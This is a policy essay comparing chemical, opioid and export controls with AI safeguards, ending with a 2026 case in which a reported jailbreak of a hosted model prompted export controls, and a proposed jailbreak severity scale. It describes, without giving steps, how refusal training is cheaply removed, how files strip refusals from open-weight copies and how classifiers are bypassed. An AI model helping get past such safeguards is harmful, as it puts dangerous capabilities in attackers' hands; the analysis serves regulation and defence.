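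The lower limit is meant to allow ordinary uses while making misuse much less likely, according to the preamble in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*. The European Union (2019) considered legitimate private use above the upper limit negligible, because a weaker product or an alternative could achieve the same effect. Officials deciding on a licence must consider the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a weaker product would do.

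The regulation also excludes uniform mixtures of more than five ingredients in which every listed chemical is below 1%. The number of ingredients is presumably a proxy for how hard they are to separate. The proxy might be wrong for a particular product, but a shopkeeper can check the number from the label.

Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, including those they refuse. If a country has reasonable grounds to think a chemical is dangerous below its limit, it can impose a lower limit immediately. The European Commission then has 60 days to overrule it. The Commission can also change the limits for the whole EU in response to new kinds of misuse or new test results.

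### Testing tablets against tampering

Opioid painkillers are the closest parallel to AI safeguards, because the manufacturer has to supply the dangerous ingredient and still make it hard to misuse. Some people crush slow-release tablets to snort or inject the drug, so manufacturers have designed tablets that resist this. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) describes four categories of study for testing whether the design works. The right-hand column of the table below gives each one's nearest equivalent for an AI model.

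| Category | What the study measures | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguard | Cost of removing refusals or restoring filtered knowledge |
| 2. Drug levels in the body | How much drug people absorb from tampered and intact tablets | Score of the modified model on a proxy test |
| 3. Trials of abuse potential | How much experienced recreational users like the tampered product | How much the modified model helps people in a controlled trial |
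| 4. After sale | Whether abuse, addiction, overdose and death fall | Misuse of the model and its modified copies after release |

Most of the AI experiments described so far belong to the first two categories.

In the first category of studies, testers try to defeat the tablet's safeguard, starting with simple methods and household tools before trying more sophisticated ones. They may ask people who abuse opioids how they would do it. Once a method succeeds, they needn't try harder ones. In terms of the earlier formula, they are looking for the smallest budget $B$ at which the product fails, rather than fixing a budget and measuring what can be done with it. An AI regulator could ask for the same figure, which would stay useful even if the regulator later chose a different budget. The methods that release the most drug are then used in the later studies, so volunteers try the tablet after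 the most effective tampering.

Category 3 studies use a scale of "drug liking" from 0 to 100, on which 50 is neutral. The company has to show statistically that

$$\mu_C-\mu_T>\delta^*(\mu_C-50)$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average peak score for an ordinary version of the drug, and $\mu_T$ is the average for the new tablet after tampering. The company chooses $\delta^*$, a fraction between 0 and 1, before the study begins. If the ordinary drug scores 85 and the fraction is 0.2, the new tablet has to score more than 7 points lower. The ordinary drug must also score at least 15 points higher than a placebo. Otherwise, a low score for the new tablet might only mean that the volunteers could not tell drugs apart. Testing an elicitation method on a password-locked model serves the same purpose.

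FDA doesn't set a fixed figure for how much a tablet must deter abuse, because it expects products to improve. It compares each product with those already on the market, and a tablet that resists tampering less than an approved competitor may not qualify to be labeled abuse-deterrent. Labels must warn that abuse is still possible. They describe the laboratory studies only in general terms, to avoid providing a "road map" for defeating the product. An AI regulator could similarly publish the cost and outcome of a tampering test and keep the method confidential.

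### OxyContin and Opana ER

Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin, which is hard to crush or dissolve, is the best-studied case. According to *Protocol: changes in rates of opioid overdose and poisoning events*, a published research plan, the tablets went on sale in August 2010, and in April 2013 the FDA approved a label stating that they were expected to reduce abuse by snorting and injection.

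FDA's advisers reviewed four required studies of the tablet in September 2020. Most of the advisers thought it had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection, but not overall opioid abuse or overdose, according to the medical news site MDedge. FDA staff had also found no robust evidence of a meaningful fall in overall abuse, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*. This fits the tablet's design, which did nothing to prevent people from swallowing several tablets whole, the most common way to abuse such drugs. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* notes that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve snorting or injecting oral medicines.

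Some users also switched to heroin, though researchers disagree about how far the new tablet caused this. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* summarises work by Cicero and colleagues, who found more heroin use among people entering treatment after the change. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites other research that dates the switch to before 2010. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* (Zhao and Sun, 2026) cites evidence that abuse of OxyContin itself fell by 35%, and studies both for and against a move to heroin. Zhao and Sun also compared states where misuse had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. They found evidence that the reformulation increased drug arrests and car theft, although the two groups of states may have differed in ways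 their statistical controls missed.

Opana ER, another slow-release opioid, had a worse outcome. Endo Pharmaceuticals reformulated it in 2012 to resist snorting and injection. FDA approved the new tablet but refused to let Endo label it as abuse-deterrent, because the data did not show that it would meaningfully reduce abuse. Users then moved from snorting the drug to injecting it, and FDA (2017) linked the injections to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. In March 2017, FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. FDA asked Endo to withdraw it in June, and Endo agreed in July. It was the first time FDA had asked a company to stop selling an opioid because of abuse.

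An AI safeguard could also shift misuse to other methods. A model that resists fine-tuning may still use dangerous documents that someone supplies, as the models trained on filtered data did. If a tester measures only fine-tuning, the safeguard looks successful even though attackers have an easier method. Testers should try the other likely methods after each improvement, and regulators should watch whether total misuse falls after release.

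### Applying these rules to AI models

The American treatment of mixtures is a good template for an AI standard. A regulator could publish a clear numerical limit for ordinary cases and let a developer whose model exceeds it apply for an exemption, with evidence that the dangerous ability is hard to recover. The developer knows the model best and profits from releasing it, so it is reasonable to make the developer pay for the testing, though an outside team would still need to check the evidence. The developer should also have to report later changes to the model, as chemical manufacturers report changes of formula.

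A rule based on purpose, like the ban on chemical weapons, is more useful against people who modify models than against developers. A developer may intend a model for coding and medicine, but a stranger may modify it to cause harm. A government can use such a rule to punish the stranger, as the US can prosecute someone who misuses an exempt mixture, but not to determine which models need testing.

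The numerical limit is the hardest part of chemical controls to copy for AI models. A limit on concentration works because concentration indicates how much effort it takes to recover an ingredient. To recover a kilogram from a mixture that contains 1% of the ingredient, a trafficker has to buy and process at least 100 kilograms of the mixture, compared with 5 kilograms at 20%, and has to do the same again for the next kilogram. Nobody has shown that the share of dangerous documents in a model's training data, which may look like a concentration, predicts how much work a modifier would need to do, and one person has to do that work only once. A model's score for dangerous capability after a standard set of modifications would be a better basis for a limit, though it takes far more work to measure than the concentration of a chemical.

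Chemicals are also easier to track than model weights. A factory uses up its stock as it makes other products, so an inspector can compare what it bought with what it used and what is left. Running a model doesn't use up its weights, and nobody can tell from the original how many copies exist. The developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious requests, as a chemical seller watches for suspicious orders. With an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the government sees what most users do, although they can find modified versions that people share publicly.

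The DEA can end an exemption before the next shipment, and the FDA could get Opana ER off the market. A regulator can't recall an open-weight model, so the recovery test has to come before release and leave some margin for easier methods that nobody has invented yet.

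## Export controls: design, capability and what a user can change

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many controlled items are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so officials often can't tell from the item what a buyer will do with it. Export officials have no single measure like concentration, which chemical regulators can use. Their rules variously depend on what the maker designed an item to do, the most it can do, and whether the user can change it.

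### Purpose of design

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the US list of controlled dual-use items. Many entries cover equipment "specially designed" for a sensitive purpose. BIS's *Part 772* defines that term with one step that catches items and another that releases some of them.

The catch step covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the list. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a controlled item. On its own, this step would cover every bolt in a fighter aircraft. The release step therefore excludes screws, washers, springs and similar hardware, along with parts that do the same job in an uncontrolled product already in production. It also excludes parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products, and general-purpose items developed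 with no particular product in mind. To use either of the last two exclusions, a company needs documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts.

The release step doesn't apply to whole products. *Specially Designed FAQs*, published by BIS, explains that the "peculiarly responsible" test alone determines whether they count as specially designed. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener. One entry on the list controls equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically, and an opener also sends a coded signal that triggers something at a distance. But the opener falls outside the entry because its short range and simple coding mean it lacks the properties that matter there, even though someone could misuse it.

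If an AI rule used this definition, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could probably get it released from control, because the company's plans and contracts would show that it intended the chatbot for coding and customer service. Refusal training would be further evidence of a harmless purpose. But removing that training can cost a few dollars, and the developer's intentions don't affect what the model can do afterwards. A test of purpose would release the guarded French model from the earlier example.

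Like the ban on chemical weapons, the definition works better against people who modify models. Under BIS's rules, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, so someone who fine-tuned a general model to attack power grids would have made something specially designed for that purpose. But that person would be hard to find, since they may be anonymous and abroad.

### Capability, with the limits ignored

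The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement among governments to restrict missile exports, relies more on capability. The strictest category in its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) includes any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. This covers satellite launchers and research rockets as well as ballistic missiles, because a peaceful purpose doesn't change how far a rocket can fly. According to the MTCR, member governments apply the "greatest restraint" to exports in this category.

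A rocket can usually fly farther with a lighter load, so a manufacturer could avoid the category by advertising a combination of range and payload that misses one of the limits. Governments therefore consider how far the user could trade one for the other. In the invented examples below, every 100 kg removed from the load adds 25 km of range, and every 100 kg added takes 25 km away. (For a real rocket the relationship isn't a straight line.)

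| Invented rocket | Advertised payload | Advertised range | Range with 500 kg | In the strictest category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 kg | 240 km | 315 km | Yes |
| B | 300 kg | 360 km | 310 km | Yes |
| C | 700 kg | 220 km | 270 km | No |

None of the three meets both limits as advertised. If $R(p)$ is the greatest range with a payload of $p$, and range always falls as payload rises, officials need to check only one point:

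$$R(500\ \text{kg})\ge 300\ \text{km}$$

A rocket that can carry a heavier load for 300 km can also carry 500 kg that far, so no other payload needs checking.

Suppose the maker of rocket A adds software that shuts down the engine after 250 km. Under the MTCR, the range is still 315 km. Governments calculate range from the rocket's design characteristics, with full fuel tanks and the best trajectory, and ignore "operational restrictions" and limits that data links impose, so they don't have to estimate how long it would take to remove the software.

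Refusal training and filters are the AI equivalent of that software. A rule modelled on the MTCR would measure a model without them, however long they took to remove. The companion sentence in Executive Order 14110 had much the same effect. Such a rule is predictable and prevents developers from using an untested safeguard to avoid control, but it also gives them no reason to build better safeguards.

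The trade-off between range and payload has a rough equivalent in computing. A company that serves millions of people may allow each request only a modest number of tokens, while one determined user can spend 30 million on a single problem. A tester who used the company's normal setting would be like an official who measured rocket A's range only with its advertised load. Under the MTCR's approach, the tester would choose the setting that gives the highest score within the budget.

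The definition of range counts the removal of limits in full but leaves out most of what would correspond to teaching a model something new, such as rebuilding the rocket with a larger engine. One entry goes further and covers certain metal-forming machines that have computer control or that, according to the manufacturer's specification, could be fitted with it. Officials can check the specification without testing the machine. An AI regulator could similarly count any tool or fine-tuning method that a developer's documentation supports, although developers are unlikely to document how to remove a refusal.

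The MTCR annex defines three phrases that demand progressively less of a connection between an item and its dangerous use:

| Phrase | What it requires | Example in the annex | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | No other function or use | Machine that can make only one type of component | Model useful only for cyberattacks |
| "Designed or modified" | Properties that fit the item for the use; other uses allowed | Coated pump designed for a missile but usable with other corrosive fluids | General model fine-tuned for cyberattacks |
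| "Capable of" or "usable in" | Suitability, with no adaptation needed | Memory circuit built to military specification | Any model good enough to help with an attack |

"Specially designed" is much narrower here than in the American regulations, where an item can have other uses and still be covered. A legislature that used the phrase in an AI law without defining it would invite years of argument over which meaning it intended. "Capable of" would be too broad, since it would cover a large share of today's general-purpose models.

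### Encryption that the user can't change

Encryption rules come closest to addressing modification. BIS controls many products that use encryption to keep data confidential if the key is longer than 56 bits. Ordinary phones and web browsers use much longer keys, so the rules would be unworkable without an exemption for mass-market products.

To qualify, a product must be generally available to the public, and the user must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier. The user must also be unable to change its cryptographic functions easily. BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)* lists factors the agency considers, including the price, the quantity sold, the skill needed to use the product and the typical customer. A component sold separately can also qualify, but it must not alter the encryption in an existing mass-market product or add new functions. Products that qualify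 move to a less strictly controlled category and need no licence for most destinations, although some still require a report or a review.

The condition that users can't easily change the encryption is sensible because a user who could replace it might end up with a product that BIS would have treated differently. "Easily" is as vague here as in Executive Order 14110, but doubt about it has the opposite effect. The order covered a model if someone could easily modify it, whereas a product stays under the ordinary export controls unless its maker can show that users can't easily modify it. A company that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to make its product hard to change and to keep evidence that it did.

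An open-weight model protected by refusal training would fail this condition, because researchers have removed such training cheaply. A hosted model might pass if its developer offered no fine-tuning or screened it effectively.

BIS has a separate rule for encryption that is present in a product but switched off. According to BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, the product stays outside the main control until someone activates the encryption, provided that the activation mechanism is secure. The manufacturer has to build the mechanism and tie it uniquely to one copy of the product or to one customer, for example with a licence key based on the device's serial number. If the mechanism isn't secure, the main control applies from the start.

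According to BIS's outline of the rules, a licence key that turns on controlled encryption is also controlled, under its own entry on the list. BIS can therefore let the product be exported freely while its encryption is dormant, and regulate the key that would activate it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group behind these rules, introduced the concept in 2010. Its member governments agreed to revise the definition in December 2014 because, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), the original did not explicitly rule out some ways a manufacturer could get around the controls.

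This rule is a better model for AI safeguards than the MTCR's because it counts a working lock in a product's favour. It also offers a test of whether a lock works, which is that a licence key for one device doesn't unlock the next. Refusals in open-weight models fail this test, because a method that strips them from one copy works on every copy. Modifiers can even share the small file that *Badllama 3* describes, which removes the refusals from any copy of the model. A government could try to control such files as BIS controls licence keys, but thousands of models without safeguards are already public.

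Developers have more control over hosted models. They can keep a sensitive ability switched off for the public and enable it for a particular laboratory after checking who works there. The permission applies only to that laboratory, and the developer can withdraw it. Jailbreaks remain the weak point because users can share them.

### Chips redesigned to fit the rule

Even a precise capability limit can fail if it measures the wrong thing. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered only chips that met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processed. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Fast connections matter because many chips work together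 to train a large model.

Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection speed was exactly 600. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a connection speed of 400. It later sold the H800, a similarly altered version of its newer H100.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB per second) | Covered by 2022 limits? | Covered by 2023 limits? |
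|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

BIS expected that buyers might modify chips, so its 2022 limits also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach the higher connection speed. Nvidia said that nobody could do this with the A800. Buyers apparently did not get around the restriction, but the chips were still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

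In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on connection speed, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be covered. BIS also added a measure called *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. A chip that scored only 1,600 was covered if its density was at least 5.92. A lower tier began at a score of 2,400 for less dense chips.

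Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. Its fast connections and fast memory are valuable for running large models, but the new limits measured neither. In April 2025 the government further restricted certain companies' AI chips (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026), and these restrictions included a licence requirement for the H20.

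Companies can also use a restricted chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

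Nvidia did nothing improper by designing chips to a published limit, and AI developers would do the same. If a rule depended on one multiple-choice test, a developer could filter the material those questions cover out of its training data and leave related abilities intact. A regulator would need several measures of the dangerous ability, including some tests it doesn't publish. It would also need to write the threshold carefully the first time, because a later correction can't undo earlier releases, just as changing the rule in 2023 didn't bring back the A800s Nvidia had already sold.

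### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, BIS extended export controls to AI model weights for the first time. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". This meant models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that exporting those weights to any country would have required a licence. A companion provision covered some weights produced abroad with American technology.

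Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not cover models whose weights were freely available. This follows a general principle of export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. BIS also puts publicly available encryption outside its regulations.

The rule had to deal with companies that trained an open model further in private. The resulting model was unpublished, although most of the computing behind it had gone into the published original. BIS covered such a model only if the further training itself used a large amount of computing. This reasonably separated substantially new models from adjusted copies, but, like the reporting rule proposed in 2024, it would have missed changes that need little computing, such as the removal of refusals.

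The Diffusion Rule therefore applied to the weights that outsiders would find hardest to obtain and exempted those that anyone could download and change. This suited its main purpose of keeping the most advanced American models from rival governments. A licence requirement can stop a company from sending a secret file abroad, but it can't do much about a file that is already on thousands of computers. For the same reason, the rule is little help in classifying an open-weight model before its release, when a government could still act.

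BIS never enforced the control on weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, later found that this announcement was not a final action. The licence requirement stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for about 18 months after the announcement, until BIS formally repealed the rule in late 2026, as Gayed reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

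### Catching by capability and releasing by security

For AI, the MTCR's method is the best way to decide which models need attention. Testers would measure the model without its safeguards and at the settings that make it most capable, and nobody would have to guess what the developer intended. The objection is that the method is too broad for AI. Few companies build large rockets, and nearly all of them expect to deal with governments, whereas general-purpose models have more than a billion users, and the knowledge that makes a model dangerous in biology also makes it useful to doctors. If every model above the threshold faced the same restrictions, the government would spend most of its effort on models whose safeguards were working.

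The rule would therefore need a release step. The one in the definition of "specially designed" is unsuitable because documents about a developer's purpose don't bind someone who modifies the model. The rule for dormant encryption offers a better condition, under which a model above the threshold is released from the stricter duties if a secure mechanism keeps the dangerous ability switched off. On the evidence so far, a hosted model could qualify while its developer protected the weights and controlled fine-tuning, but an open-weight model that relied on refusal training could not.

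BIS can give a manufacturer fairly clear instructions about a secure licence key, because cryptographers know how to tie a key to one device. Nobody can yet offer the same assurance that a model's refusals will hold, even when the model runs on a company's own servers. If someone found a reliable way past a hosted model's safeguards, its release from controls would have to lapse, or at least prompt a new review. The Commerce Department faced roughly that situation in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models after a reported bypass. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented.

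## The Fable 5 export order and the rating of jailbreaks

The two Anthropic models in the June 2026 order, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same model with different safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

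Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, small AI systems that act as filters against hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, and made this "safety margin" wider than for any earlier model. It also trained the model to refuse some requests, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Fable 5's observed hacking behaviour was therefore modest, but its latent capability was roughly that of Mythos 5 for anyone who could get past all the safeguards.

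### From release to withdrawal

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

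The two sides describe 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

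Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, because he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government presumably released Mythos 5 first because it knew who would be using it.

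Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. These conditions cover Anthropic's conduct and don't state how resistant to jailbreaks Fable 5 had to be, so another developer could not use them to tell whether its own model would pass.

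### The government's account

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, and his department declined to comment, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post as saying that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse (*They screwed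 us*, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

The bypass may not have been the only motive for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a fear that China could copy Mythos through distillation. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised Chinese access during their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought the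 company had invited it by advertising how dangerous its product was. Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes. Because the order may have had several motives, it is poor evidence of how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government will act.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in its breadth.

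According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two provisions. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

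Neither law was an obvious fit. The regulation deals with particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Both laws control "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights. According to Mayer Brown, if the order covered the models themselves, it was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

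It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its users never receive the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that power.

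Commerce could answer that foreign users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the rules for ordinary software treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make model access one.

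In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and called the legal authority for the order at least plausible. He argues that weights fit the law best, but that a control on weights would reach only Anthropic's foreign employees. He also suggests that some of the model's answers may be controlled technology because they help people develop tools for cyberattacks. Commerce could then justify a ban on all foreign access only by arguing that the safeguards did not reliably stop such answers. On that theory, the legality of the order would depend on how easily users could get past the classifiers.

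Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Four House members from both parties had already written to Lutnick to ask what standard he was applying. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

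### What a working bypass proves

An administration official partly answered the lawmakers' question, telling Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger lies in the underlying model, and a working bypass is evidence that outsiders can reach it. One report includes only some of the answers the method might produce, and whoever finds the next method may not report it. Sacks thought it was hard to deny that a bypass was serious if it made a cyberweapon usable.

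Anthropic looked instead at the answers. In its tests, three less capable models (Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) also found the vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported. In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because defenders need this sort of help. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

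That last argument is strong because nobody knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A rule that disqualified a model for any bypass would therefore apply to every hosted model that relies on safeguards to block a dangerous ability.

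Anthropic's tests are also good evidence about the answers in the Amazon report, and the government has published nothing that contradicts them. They are weaker evidence about the method used to get those answers. If someone tricked the guarded French model into saying *bonjour*, a phrasebook could match the output, but an examiner would still want to know whether the trick worked for a whole conversation.

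The way to find out is to try the method on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Because the two products share a model, Mythos 5's score is a rough guide to what Fable 5 could do without its extra safeguards. Let $S_F$ be Fable 5's score on such tasks as released, $S_J$ its score with the jailbreak, and $S_M$ the score of Mythos 5. The share of the hidden ability that the jailbreak recovers is

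$$r=\frac{S_J-S_F}{S_M-S_F}$$

Suppose that Mythos 5 completes 60 of 100 such tasks and Fable 5 completes none (the numbers are invented). A jailbreak that lets Fable 5 complete 3 recovers 5% of the ability, and one that lets it complete 54 recovers 90%. The government reacted as if the jailbreak were closer to the 90% case, while Anthropic described something closer to the 5% case. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the NSA reportedly thought that someone could remove the guardrails, but neither published scores of this kind to support its position.

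A *universal* jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would come closest to recovering everything. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found one for Fable 5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that independent testers found none in August either, though they found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers also found none for GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one in six hours in April, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. OpenAI may have fixed it before August, or the testers may have missed it. The CNAS paper adds that the institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself.

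### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it proposed a common way to rate such findings. It then published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine a finding's level.

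| Axis | Scores zero or low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

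The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers scores lower on this axis because the attacker needs that expertise to pick out the right ones. The third axis, ease of weaponization, concerns skill with language models, and raters assume that the attacker already has the instructions for the jailbreak.

Calling the four scores $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$, in the order of the table, the rule is

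$$\text{level}=0\ \text{ if } g=0,\qquad \text{level}\ge L(g+b+w+d)\ \text{ if } g>0$$

where $L$ converts the total into a level. The inequality expresses the floor rule, under which raters may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is severe enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Other possible reasons are that no fix is available soon, or that the jailbreak is worse in combination with others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples at both ends. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a database attack familiar from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

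Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the level would drop to CJS-0.

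Under this rule, the Amazon finding would presumably be CJS-0 as well. Anthropic's tests showed no capability gain, so scoring would stop before raters considered how easy the bypass was. That is a defensible way to rate what an attacker obtained, but it reflects the position its authors took in the June dispute. An official who thought the answers were only a sample of what the bypass could produce would want raters to test the method on harder tasks before scoring it zero.

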